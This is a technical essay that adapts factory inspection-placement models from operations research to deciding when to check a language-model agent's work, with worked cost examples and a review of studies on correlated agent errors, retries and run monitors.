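# Where production-line inspection models fail for language-model agents

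## What does a production-line inspection model assume and recommend?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task over many actions. A user sets a goal, such as fixing a software bug. The model produces reasoning and an action, such as a command to open a file. The program executes the action and returns the result to the model, which produces the next action. Each round is a step, and one attempt at the task, from first step to last, is a run (research papers often say "trajectory").

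An agent sometimes makes a mistake, such as editing the wrong function or misreading an error message, and later steps build on it. The operator can check the work by interrupting the run and inspecting what the agent has done so far. The verifier, which carries out the check, can be a test program, a person or, often, another call to a language model. Frequent checks cost money, while rare checks allow more work to be built on an error and then thrown away.

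Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning decisions, has studied this trade-off in factories since the 1960s. Its serial inspection models choose which stages of a production line to inspect so that the expected total cost is lowest. The same calculations can be applied to agents with almost no change in notation, but the results hold only if the models' assumptions are true of agents.

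### The factory's problem

A serial production line is a row of stages, each of which performs one operation on an item and has some probability of spoiling it. The planner may place an inspection station after any stage. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006) describe the two extremes in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing processes*. A factory that inspects only finished products spends little on inspection, but it loses the cost of every operation on each product it scraps. Inspecting after every operation lets the factory scrap defective items before it spends more on them, but it then spends heavily on inspection.

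The model adds up four costs: operations, inspections, defects that inspectors find, and defects that reach the customer. The factory repairs, replaces or scraps an item that an inspector finds defective. If the defect reaches the customer, the factory pays for the field repair and perhaps for a recall and a damaged reputation. Trippi's MIT master's thesis, *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (1968), also separates out a loss that is easy to overlook, the money spent on further processing of an item that an earlier stage has already ruined. This is probably the most familiar of these losses in work with agents.

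Most of these models assume that an item is either good or defective and that the customer can always tell which. For an agent, this means assuming that the finished task is either right or wrong and that which one it is eventually becomes known.

### All or nothing, then a shortest route

For a production line that works in batches, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) proved in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest when each stage inspects either every item or none, rather than a fraction of them. With the plan for all other stages fixed, every item at a stage costs the same to inspect. The planner can't tell good items from bad ones in advance, so inspecting any item also saves the same amount on average. If inspecting one item saves more than it costs, so does inspecting each of the others. According to Trippi, White proved the matching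 result for repairable defects in 1966.

An agent operator handles runs one at a time instead of in batches, so the fraction inspected becomes the probability of checking a given run at a given step. The theorem implies that checking at random gains nothing as long as the runs look alike from outside.

The result reduces the problem to a yes-or-no decision at each stage, but twenty stages still allow 2^20 plans, about a million. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, found that trying every plan becomes impractical in most settings beyond eighteen workstations. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving shorter pieces of the chain of decisions first and storing the answers. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* already used it, both for a factory that must hold a given quality level and for one that pays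 a fixed amount per outgoing defect.

White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort on a Production Line* (1969) treats the choice of where to inspect as a shortest-route problem. The model has a point for the start of the line and one after each stage, with an arrow from each point to every later point. An arrow from point i to point j means inspecting after stage i and next after stage j, and its length is the expected cost of that stretch of the line. Each route from start to finish is a complete inspection plan, and the shortest route is the plan with the lowest expected cost. For twenty stages, this means calculating the costs of 210 arrows instead of a million plans. White assumed that each stage introduces defects with a known probability, regardless of what happened at earlier stages (an independent Bernoulli process), and solved the problem for both unlimited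 and limited numbers of inspectors.

A version by Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit from a Serial Production Line*, fits agents best, because a failed item goes back to the last inspection point and through the same operations again. An agent system can do the same by rollback: it returns the run to a saved state and continues from there. Leaving out Raviv's charge for station equipment, the recursion is

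F(0) = 0

F(j) = the smallest value, over all i < j, of F(i) + C(i, j)

C(i, j) = [a(i+1) + … + a(j) + s(i, j)] / Q(i, j)

Q(i, j) = q(i+1) × … × q(j)

F(j) is the lowest expected cost of getting an item through stage j and past an inspection there. C(i, j) is the length of the arrow from i to j. The cost of performing operation k is a(k), and s(i, j) is the cost of an inspection after stage j when the last one came after stage i. The probability that operation k succeeds on an item that arrives sound is q(k). Q(i, j) is the product of the q(k) for the operations after stage i up to and including stage j, so it is the probability that the whole segment goes through without a defect. The formula divides by Q because the line repeats the segment until it passes, which takes 1/Q attempts on average.

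A planner may also leave the end of the line uninspected. If the last inspection comes after stage i of N, the remaining stages cost a(i+1) + … + a(N) for one pass of work, plus [1 − Q(i, N)] × R, where R is the penalty for delivering a defective product. The lowest total cost is the smaller of F(N) and the minimum, over i, of F(i) plus the cost of the remaining stages.

The model assumes that the cost of a segment depends only on the positions of the inspections at its two ends. *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes*, a Bell Labs paper, states this condition explicitly, assuming a perfectly reliable test whose cost depends only on its position and the position of the previous test. Anything that passes a perfect inspection is sound, so the planner can ignore its earlier history.

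### A run of twenty steps

The production-line model can be applied to an agent whose run has 20 steps. The fresh-error rate, meaning the probability that a step goes wrong given that every earlier step was right, is 0.05. Each step costs 1 and each check costs 2. The checks are perfect, and when a segment fails a check, the agent rolls back to the last state that passed and redoes the segment. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

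Let the spacing m be the number of steps between one check and the next. A run then has 20/m segments. One attempt at a segment costs m + 2 and passes with probability 0.95^m, so the expected cost of the run is

(20/m) × (m + 2) / 0.95^m

| Spacing m | Chance that a segment passes | Steps, first pass | Checks, first pass | Redone work | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20 | 40 | 3.2 | 63.2 |
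| 2 | 90% | 20 | 20 | 4.3 | 44.3 |
| 4 | 81% | 20 | 10 | 6.8 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 77% | 20 | 8 | 8.2 | 36.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 20 | 4 | 16.1 | 40.1 |
| 20 | 36% | 20 | 2 | 39.4 | 61.4 |

The middle columns show why an intermediate spacing is best. An operator who checks after every step loses almost nothing to rework but spends twice as much on checking as on the work. With a single check at the end, checking costs very little, but almost two runs in three fail, and each failure throws away all twenty steps. As the spacing grows, the checking cost falls quickly and then levels off, while the rework cost rises faster and faster, because a longer segment fails more often and costs more to repeat. The two costs are about equal at a spacing of 5.

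Calculus gives the same answer in general form. If a check takes as much work as c steps and the fresh-error rate is p, total work is lowest when the number of steps between checks, m, satisfies m × (m + c) = c / λ, where λ = −ln(1 − p). For c = 2 and p = 0.05, this gives m = 5.3. Halving the error rate raises the best spacing to about 8, while cutting the work per check to a quarter instead lowers it to about 3. In Raviv's experiments with a line of 100 machines, the inspection stations were also spaced farther apart as each machine's success probability rose from 0.9 towards 1.

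The recursion also considers unevenly spaced checks, but they do not help in this example because every step is alike. The lowest-cost plan checks after steps 5, 10, 15 and 20. The best plan with only three checks, in segments of 7, 7 and 6, costs 36.7.

Whether to check at all depends on R, the penalty for a wrong result. A run without checks has an expected cost of 20 + 0.64R, since it ends wrong with probability 0.64. This is lower than the 36.2 expected with four checks as long as R is less than about 25 steps' worth of work. As R rises past that value, the best plan goes directly from no checks to four. Trippi found a similar jump on a line of ten stages, where the best number of stations fell directly from ten to five as the fixed cost of a station passed roughly 17 dollars.

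In his larger example, the first few inspections bring nearly all the savings, and adding too many costs little. The example is a line of 48 identical small operations, loosely modelled on electronics assembly, with a batch of 1,000 units and a penalty of 20 dollars for each defective unit shipped. With no inspection, the batch lost 19,386 dollars to quality costs. One inspection at the end brought that down to 4,548. The optimum was four stations, roughly evenly spaced, at 3,580 dollars. A fifth station raised the total by less than a dollar, and ten stations brought it to 3,740. Moving a given number of stations while keeping them roughly evenly spaced changed the total by a tenth of a percent or less.

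The cost of the twenty-step run is more sensitive to extra checks. Making ten checks instead of four raises it by 22 percent, because one check costs as much as two steps. Trippi warned that less favourable figures could change his results, and in one variation they did. When he let the cost of an operation rise along the line, the optimal number of stations went from four to eighteen, concentrated towards the end, where more money had already been spent on a spoiled item.

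### When the inspector makes mistakes

The classical authors knew that an inspector can reject a sound item (a type I error) or pass a defective one (a type II error). For agents, the matching terms are the false alarm, in which a check rejects correct work, and the conditional miss rate, the probability that the verifier passes the work given that the work is wrong. Of the 58 papers that Mandroli and colleagues classify, 32 assume perfect inspection, 19 allow for both kinds of error and 7 allow for only one.

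Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, were among the first to solve the placement problem with imperfect inspection. The difficulty is that the slate no longer comes clean. Some defects slip past each inspection, so the planner has to carry forward an estimate of how bad the items still are. The recursion therefore needs a second variable. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, write one out for several types of defect; with a single type it reads

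J(n, x) = the smaller of

(no inspection) J(n+1, x + d(n+1))

(inspection) t(n) + r(n) × [x − β + α] + J(n+1, β + d(n+1))

J(N+1, x) = f × x

Here x is the expected number of detectable defects on an item when it arrives at inspection stage n, and J(n, x) is the lowest expected cost from that stage onwards. The test costs t(n), and each repair costs r(n). The test misses β defects and reports α false ones, so the factory pays for x − β + α repairs. Another d(n+1) defects become detectable at the next stage. Each defect that leaves the plant costs f. The planner starts from the last line, where the cost is f times the number of defects left, and works backwards.

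Eppen and Hurst proved that the cost function at every stage of their model is piecewise linear and concave, meaning it consists of straight segments, each with a lower slope than the one before. Chevalier and Wein's recursion shows why one would expect this if the test misses a fixed share of defects and raises a fixed number of false alarms. The recursion's last line is linear in x, each option then adds linear terms to a concave function, and the smaller of two concave functions is also concave. The result is usually a threshold rule, under which items are inspected if they are likely enough to be defective and otherwise let through. Eppen and Hurst found that this rule does not hold in general, because two concave curves can cross more than once. Shetwan and colleagues report that Eppen and Hurst's factory, unlike Raviv's, removes every rejected unit, good or defective, and takes whatever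 salvage value it has.

Inspectors also differ from one another and from day to day. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems*, compared "predictable" fallibility, where error rates are known and constant, with "erratic" fallibility, where the inspector's performance is a random variable. Under certain conditions, the level of predictable error changed both the number and the positions of inspection stations. Erratic error had little effect. An operator who trusts this result would measure a verifier's average error rates and not worry much about how much they vary.

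Constant error rates are easy to add to the twenty-step run. Suppose the check rejects one correct segment in ten and misses nothing. Each segment then passes with nine tenths of its former probability, so every total in the table grows by a ninth. The best spacing is still 5, with an expected cost of 40.2. Misses can lower the expected cost while making more runs end wrong. Suppose instead that the check passes one wrong segment in ten, and that later checks look only at their own segments. At a spacing of 5, the expected cost falls slightly, to 35.2, because the agent redoes less work, but 11 percent of runs now end wrong. Ballou and Pazer accounted for such errors by minimising the cost per good unit that the customer accepts. By that measure, the check that misses errors is worse than the perfect one, at 39.5 per correct run against 36.2.

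Chevalier and Wein applied their model to a Hewlett-Packard plant that tested every circuit board in three stages, first its individual components, then the board's function, then the assembled product. Inspection made up about half of the plant's manufacturing cost, and about 55 percent of the components that the component test rejected were good. For each of three representative boards, the model recommended dropping at least one test, with calculated savings in inspection costs of 20, 23 and 6.5 percent. The plant later dropped the component test for a number of boards, but its engineers could not isolate the savings from this change.

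The authors acknowledge that they never managed to apply the full model, because the quality of a board at one test depends on the tests before it and all the plant's records came from a single inspection policy. An agent operator whose logs all come from one checking schedule has the same problem, since the logs do not contain the error rates that another schedule would produce.

### What has to be true

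Five assumptions hold this machinery up, and the classical literature is looser about some of them than its reputation suggests.

White and Trippi both assume that stages are independent. Raviv points out that his recursion does not need this assumption, because he defines each success rate as conditional on the item having been sound beforehand. The 0.05 in the twenty-step run is a conditional rate of this kind. It differs from the average error rate, which is the share of all steps that are wrong and so also counts steps that follow an earlier error. Raviv's formula does require a second attempt at a segment to have the same chance of success as the first, regardless of the earlier failure. He adds that independence is reasonable only while the machines are in a stable condition; a machine that drifts out of adjustment calls for process monitoring, which uses the dependence that these models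 leave out.

In the simpler models, an inspector can find any defect that has arisen since the last inspection. Chevalier and Wein let some defects become detectable only at later tests. Raviv covers the opposite case, where a part becomes impossible to inspect later, as a circuit board does once it is inside a laptop. That model deletes the arrows that would postpone the part's inspection too long. Agent errors often resemble the defects that become detectable only later. A latent error is already present in the run, but nothing yet shows it to be wrong.

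The classical models make their strictest assumptions about the inspector and the production line. Even Chevalier and Wein assume that a test's measurement error is independent of the true value it measures. Trippi assumes that the manufacturing process stays fixed while an inspection plan is in force. Mandroli and colleagues make a related criticism of the whole tradition, that this kind of inspection removes bad products but does not improve the process that makes them. A separate literature on placing sensors to trace the cause of defects developed for that reason. Defective parts also don't repair themselves, so the models have no term for self-repair, in which an agent corrects its own error while working, without a check.

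| Assumption | Its form in the model | How an agent run can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | Each stage spoils an item with a known probability, whatever happened at earlier stages | One misread file makes the next several steps wrong too |
| Only inspection removes errors | A defect stays on the item until an inspector finds it | A command fails, and the agent goes back and corrects its own earlier edit |
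| A defect is visible once it exists | An inspector can find every defect that has arisen since the last inspection | A wrong guess about what the user wants passes every check until the last |
| The inspector's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's | Miss and false-alarm rates are constants, or vary at random | A verifier built from the same language model accepts the errors that model tends to make |
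| Inspecting leaves later work unchanged | Later stages keep their defect rates whether or not an inspection took place | The agent reads the verifier's objection and changes course, sometimes away from a correct solution |

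## Are an agent's errors independent from step to step?

White's shortest-route model assumes that errors at different stages are independent. This is often reasonable for machines, since a lathe slipping doesn't make a drill press more likely to slip an hour later. But a language model reads the record of the run so far before it chooses each action, so a false conclusion at step 3 becomes part of its input at step 4.

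Wrong steps can cluster within a run for two reasons. The first is contagion, where one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong. For example, an agent misreads a configuration file, edits the wrong setting as a result, and then runs a test unrelated to the fault. The second is shared difficulty, where some runs are error-prone throughout because the task is obscure or the model lacks a skill. Errors cluster in these runs even though no step influences another.

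Contagion, where one error causes others, and shared difficulty, where some runs are harder throughout, look much alike in a log but affect the checking schedule differently. With perfect checks and rollback, an operator discards a segment if it contains even one wrong step, so further errors in that segment add no rework. Contagion therefore doesn't change the best schedule, provided the planner has the right rate for errors not caused by earlier ones. Under shared difficulty, any single error rate is an average over runs that need different schedules.

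Retries add another kind of dependence, but Raviv's recursion treats each attempt as independent. An agent that redoes a segment is usually the same model with the same instructions, so it may repeat its mistake. A loop that redoes the work until it passes may then never end.

### Evidence from labelled steps

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed measurement in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They analysed 2,518 runs by many different models: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on software bugs and 102 on bioinformatics analyses. The terminal runs averaged 33 steps and the software runs 28. They counted a step as an error if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution.

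Two annotators independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first mistake occurred. The terminal and software runs also had a verified right-or-wrong label for every step, taken from existing datasets. The team released the annotations as a benchmark, TRAVERSE, which contains 1,423 of the runs.

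In the software runs, steps were wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. An error was therefore 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one.

This ratio pools all the runs, so it can't show whether one error makes the next more likely or whether some runs are simply harder throughout. Suppose that 12 percent of software runs got 40.4 percent of their steps wrong, scattered at random, and that the other runs had no errors. No error would lead to another, yet a step would be wrong 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong step and 3.0 percent after a right one, as in the data.

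Two other findings make this extreme reading unlikely. In the imaginary collection, more than nine in ten first mistakes would fall within the first five steps, but the first mistakes in TRAVERSE are spread over a wide range of positions. Rahman and colleagues also had language models classify the mistakes as fresh or as consequences of earlier ones, and the fresh share fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. This second finding is weaker because two judge models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.64), and a judge that has just read about an earlier mistake may attribute later mistakes to it too often.

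Comparing steps within the same run shows more cleanly whether one error makes the next more likely, because it removes the effect of the run's overall difficulty. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and web tasks three times. For every task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by the model's own family, and counted a call as off-path if its tool was not on the list. An off-path call raised the probability that the next call was also off-path by 22.7 percentage points, against a baseline of 18.1 percent. The estimate uses 35,045 consecutive pairs of calls and accounts for differences between runs in their overall tendency to go off-path.

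The increase is slightly more than a doubling, far below TRAVERSE's factor of 11 to 14. We would expect a smaller factor within runs if difficulty explained some of the pooled factor, but the two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much difficulty contributes. An off-path call also isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that reads a long document in six calls to an unusual tool produces five off-path pairs without doing anything wrong.

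Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured how strongly a step's success correlates with every earlier step having been right. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps, the correlation was positive for both models they tested, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. When they chained ordinary questions together, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, the one where the chains of reasoning shared a context. The interval barely excluded zero and they did not correct for testing four conditions, so they treat the result as a hypothesis. The difference between the two settings makes sense if errors spread mainly through actions and their results, which an agent has to build on, since a wrong answer to an unrelated earlier question is easy to ignore.

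One result, however, suggests independence on longer tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks in which several agents' changes conflict, reports how much likelier a check on the finished task is to fail when another check has failed, relative to its overall failure rate. On tasks of nine steps or fewer, failures clustered significantly for 11 of 15 models. On tasks of twelve steps or more, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.06, close to the value of 1 expected under independence. But the checks cover separate requirements, which can fail independently even if consecutive steps do not. High failure rates also limit the ratio, which can't exceed 1.25 if each check fails 80 percent of the time.

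### How much of the clustering is task difficulty?

Running the same model on the same task several times is another way to distinguish a hard task from a run that went astray. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used such repeated runs to re-examine programs that read an unfinished run and predict whether it will fail. These programs are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Chance is 0.5, and published scores range from 0.85 to 0.94.

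The paper's opening example shows how little such a score may mean. An agent solved one task from the Django web framework in nine attempts out of ten, and another in one out of ten. A predictor that ignores the run and scores each attempt by its task's past failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs. Within either task, it does no better than chance because every attempt gets the same score.

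The same pattern appears in large collections of runs. On about 80,000 coding runs, a predictor based only on how often the model failed its other attempts at the same task scored 0.945. A predictor based on the run's first five turns scored 0.686 overall and 0.543 when runs were compared only within the same model and task. In a second collection, about 70 percent of the variation in outcomes was between model–task pairs, and the rest was between attempts by the same model at the same task.

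These are predictions of how a run ends, so they don't directly separate the two parts of TRAVERSE's ratio, but they make it likely that shared difficulty explains most of which runs fail. Within a task, failure seems to build up more gradually. On a fixed set of runs that all reached ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Lee likewise found that successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task stayed equally close to the usual tools through the first half and differed only afterwards. Neither result fits the idea that one early mistake decides the outcome.

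### The arithmetic of dependent steps

Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that two steps are right. Each is an average over all runs, including runs that have already gone wrong. The correlation ρ between the two outcomes is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes is P(both right) − p1 × p2, and the standard deviation of each is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the two-step formula that Lin and colleagues state:

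P(both right) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

If two steps are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the chance that both are right is the product of their individual chances. If the correlation is positive, the chance that both are right is higher than that product. Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect of correlation with one coin flip that decides both steps. If both steps are right on heads and wrong on tails, each is right half the time and the chance that both are right is also one half, while multiplying would give one quarter. If the first step is right only on heads and the second only on tails, they are never both right.

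For longer runs the correlations between pairs of steps are no longer enough, but the chain rule of probability is exact. Call a run clean if no step in it is wrong, and let λ(t) be the fresh-error rate at step t. Then

P(clean run of T steps) = [1 − λ(1)] × [1 − λ(2)] × … × [1 − λ(T)]

This holds whatever the dependence between steps, because each factor is already conditional on all earlier steps having been right. The product rule, by contrast, multiplies average success rates p(t), which include steps taken after an error. When errors are positively dependent, a step on a clean run is safer than the average step, so each 1 − λ(t) is at least as large as p(t), and the product rule gives too low a figure. Lin and colleagues express the difference at step k through R, the chance that all earlier steps were right, and ρ(k), the correlation they measured:

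[1 − λ(k)] − p(k) = ρ(k) × √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) × √((1 − R) / R)

The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer, so a modest correlation produces a large discrepancy late in a long run. In ALFWorld, the product rule understated the chance of a clean start at every length beyond a few steps.

For a given average error rate, the expected number of wrong steps per run is the same whether or not errors are independent. If errors tend to occur in the same runs, more runs have none.

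Take a run of twenty steps with a fresh-error rate of 2 percent, in which a wrong step makes the next one twelve times likelier to be wrong, at 24 percent. If each step depends only on the one before it, the average error rate a settles where

a = (1 − a) × 0.02 + a × 0.24

which gives 2.6 percent. The product rule then predicts that 59 percent of runs are clean, and the chain rule gives the true figure of 67 percent. A spoiled run contains about 1.5 wrong steps, against 1.3 if the errors were independent.

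The same calculation with TRAVERSE's rates shows how large the discrepancy may be in practice. It still assumes that only the previous step matters. The last two columns use the spacing formula for checks that each use as many resources as two steps.

| | Error rate after a right step | Error rate after a wrong step | Average error rate | Clean 20-step runs, product rule | Clean 20-step runs, chain rule | Best spacing from average rate | Best spacing from fresh rate |
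|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.0% | 24% | 2.6% | 59% | 67% | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| TRAVERSE, software | 3.0% | 40.4% | 4.8% | 37% | 54% | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| TRAVERSE, terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% | 11.2% | 9% | 34% | 3.2 | 5.1 |

A planner who divides the number of wrong steps in a log of terminal runs by the total number of steps would check about every three steps, when checking every five is best. That schedule costs about 8 percent more than the best one, mostly because of needless checks. To avoid this, the planner can take each position in the run, count only the runs that were still error-free when they reached it, and record the share that went wrong there.

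The number of clean runs falls quickly, though. If only a third of runs are still clean at step 20, only that third can be used to estimate the rate of first mistakes at that step. A run with a mistake can also succeed, because agents sometimes recover. In TRAVERSE, about three in ten runs with a first mistake still solved the task.

### Do correlated errors make long runs worse?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue the opposite of the result above. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped into four classes by length, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. The success rate fell from 76.3 percent in the shortest class to 52.1 percent in the longest. They say that for most models this fall is steeper than independent errors would produce, and conclude that errors at different steps must be positively correlated.

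Their appendix gives a derivation. With an error rate ε at each of T steps and a covariance of ρε² between the errors at any two steps, the variance of the number of wrong steps is

T × ε × (1 − ε) + T × (T − 1) × ρ × ε²

This is correct. The authors then infer that the chance of a run without errors is at most

exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

and this doesn't follow. Two steps are enough to refute it. Let each be wrong 5 percent of the time, and let the second be wrong exactly when the first is. The chance that both are right is 95 percent, against 90 percent for independent steps. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.95, so ρ in their notation is 19, and their bound puts the chance at no more than 86 percent. Higher variance with the same average means more runs with many errors and also more runs with none, and the derivation counts only the first effect. In the body of the paper they also put the probability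 of failure at or above something proportional to ε × e^(ρT), which exceeds 1 for a long enough run.

If the average error rate is held fixed, the effect is therefore the opposite of what they argue. Success does still fall, and the chain rule limits the possible explanations. Suppose an operator measures the fresh-error rate, which is the chance of an error at a step when the run has had none so far, on short runs and extrapolates. Long runs can do worse than the prediction only if that rate rises with length. Contagion can't raise it, because it acts only after a first error. Shared difficulty lowers it, because the error-prone runs drop out of the clean group early and leave the safer ones. With a constant rate of 2 percent, 67 percent of twenty-step runs are clean. If the rate doubles to 4 percent from step 11, 54 percent are.

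An agent's error rate could plausibly rise during a run, because the model may lose track of earlier parts of the record as the record gets longer, or because later steps may depend on more of the earlier work. Khanal and colleagues also detect what they call meltdowns, in which an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorganised. On the longest tasks, meltdowns occurred in 19 percent of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13 percent of MiniMax M2.5's. Those two models also had the best partial-credit scores on those tasks, so a meltdown is at most an ambiguous sign of a rising error rate.

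A simpler explanation is that the long tasks were different tasks from the short ones. Partial credit in software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest classes, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. According to the paper, some document tasks classed as long took an agent only four to eight tool calls. Human working time is a poor measure of the number of steps, and the paper's data can't show whether the fresh-error rate rises within a run.

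A steep decline in success as runs get longer isn't evidence of a rising error rate per step either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) warns that a high success rate at 8 steps is a poor guide to the rate at 32. A constant, independent 2 percent chance of error at each step already produces that pattern, with 85 percent of runs error-free at 8 steps and 52 percent at 32. The steepest decline in the study came from a task in which one misapplied edit early in a sequence invalidates everything after it. Dependence this strong doesn't make error-free runs rarer, but it removes the chance that a run with an error succeeds anyway.

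### When the agent tries again

The recursion's figure of 1/Q attempts for a segment that passes with probability Q can be far from correct, as repeated runs of the same tasks show. Among the 2,286 model-task pairs in Toolathlon with three complete runs, Lee counts 65.0 percent where all three runs failed, 12.5 percent where all three succeeded and 22.5 percent with mixed results. About 24 percent of the runs succeeded. If each run had succeeded independently with that probability, 45 percent of the pairs would have failed all three times, 1 percent would have succeeded all three times and 54 percent would have had mixed results. The counts imply that an attempt following a failed one succeeds only about 10 percent of the time.

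Other benchmarks show the same pattern. Khanal and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at simulated retail customer service and passed eight out of eight attempts 25 percent of the time. If the attempts were independent, it would have passed all eight only 2 percent of the time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed data in which two models each attempted 500 software tasks ten times. One model got the same result all ten times on 59 percent of the tasks, and the other did so on 65 percent.

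Each of these runs started from the beginning. A rollback in the middle of a run keeps everything before the saved state, including any wrong assumption the check didn't catch, so retries after a rollback probably resemble each other at least as much as these runs did. Within runs, Lee found that agents responded to about 47 percent of tool errors by calling the same tool again, whether or not the run went on to succeed.

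If segments differ in their chance of passing, the planner has to average 1/Q over the different kinds of segment. That average is always at least as large as 1 divided by the average of Q, and it is infinite if even a small share of segments can never pass. Suppose that the model can never pass 5 percent of the five-step segments in the worked example, and that it passes the others with the usual 77 percent probability. The chance that a segment is impossible for the model is then 19 percent after one failed attempt, 51 percent after two, and 82 percent after three. The cost formula therefore needs a limit on attempts, probably two or three with numbers like these. Beyond the limit, the operator has to change something, for instance by going back to an earlier saved state or bringing in a different model or a person.

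Lee estimates the gain from a monitor that checks runs three quarters of the way through and restarts the third that have strayed furthest from the usual tools. Among the pairs with mixed results, it would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 percent. He calculated this from recorded runs, assuming that a restarted run follows the usual path as closely as successful runs do, and hasn't tried it live. The estimate also doesn't apply to the 65 percent of pairs that failed every time.

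Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent at each boundary, and claim that this raises the success rate towards that of a single short task. It would do so only if each part is checked and failed parts succeed when retried. DeepSeek V3 succeeds on 92.9 percent of short tasks, so without retries it would complete all four parts of a split task 74 percent of the time, which is below the 79.8 percent it achieved on the longest tasks without splitting.

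### Schedules that depend on earlier results

Shared difficulty changes where checks should go. Consider the earlier twenty-step example with the same costs, but with half of all runs never erring and the other half erring at 10 percent a step. The average error rate is still 5 percent. The product rule predicts that 36 percent of runs are clean, but 56 percent are. The fresh-error rate falls from 5 percent at the first step to 2.8 percent at the tenth and 1.2 percent at the twentieth, because a growing share of the runs that are still clean are ones that never err.

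If the operator has to use one spacing for all runs, a check every five steps is still best, at an expected cost of 37.7. The model with independent errors predicted 36.2, so it slightly underestimates the cost but still picks the right schedule. Treating the two kinds of run alike causes a larger loss. If the operator knew each run's kind in advance, a sound run would need only the final check and would cost 22, while an error-prone run would do best with a check every four steps, at 45.7. The average would be 33.9, compared with 37.7 for a single spacing.

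Nobody knows the kind of run in advance, but every check provides evidence about it. A failed check here proves that the run is error-prone. A passed check lowers the probability that it is. If that probability is b before a segment of m steps, then after a pass it is

b × 0.9^m / (1 − b + b × 0.9^m)

If b starts at one half, it falls to 37 percent when the work passes a check after five steps, and to 24 percent if the record is still clean after eleven. The planner can add b to the dynamic-programming recursion, much as Chevalier and Wein's recursion carries forward the expected number of defects. The best plan checks after step 5. If the work passes, the plan checks again after step 11 and then only at the end. After any failure, it switches to checks every three or four steps.

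| Plan | Cost of a sound run | Cost of an error-prone run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every five steps | 28 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| Let the next check depend on earlier results | 26 | 47.3 | 36.7 |
| Know the kind of run in advance | 22 | 45.7 | 33.9 |

The reactive plan achieves about a quarter of the gain that advance knowledge would give, nearly all of it by leaving sound runs alone. The gain is modest because the first check takes as much work as two steps and comes after five steps, a quarter of the run.

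Operations researchers call an inspection plan dynamic if the decision to inspect an item at one station depends on what earlier stations found. In 1992 Villalobos and colleagues described models of such plans for serial lines. These plans can treat items with different inspection records differently, so the all-or-nothing rule applies separately to each group of items with the same record.

Most of the remaining gain comes from information available before the run starts. In an encouraging study of repeated attempts, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text in which model use is priced. With two million tokens, a model solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by another model's past success rates, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. It solved 173 when they were chosen with perfect knowledge of its own success rates.

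Stopping runs that a monitor flagged after five turns did much worse. Adding the monitor to the best allocation plan changed the number of solved tasks by between −4.2 and −0.6, differences too small to distinguish from zero. The monitor would have needed an estimated within-task score of 0.84 to 0.93 to help, but early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. Such monitors guess the outcome from the record of the run, whereas a check tests the work itself, so the result doesn't count against early checks. It does suggest that an operator should set the starting value of b from the task's history and update it only with real checks.

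A new task may have no history. Predictors that used only the text of the software issue and the name of the repository scored 0.60 and 0.62 in the two coding collections, which would move b only slightly from its average. On another benchmark, difficulty ratings and subject labels written by its designers scored 0.83. An operator with good labels of that kind could assign schedules before the first step, but otherwise would have to sort tasks mostly by the result of the first check.

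## Which errors does the agent repair without a check?

A crack in a casting stays until someone finds it, but an agent can undo its own mistakes as it works. An operator who schedules checks using only the rate of new errors may therefore check too often.

### How an agent undoes its own mistakes

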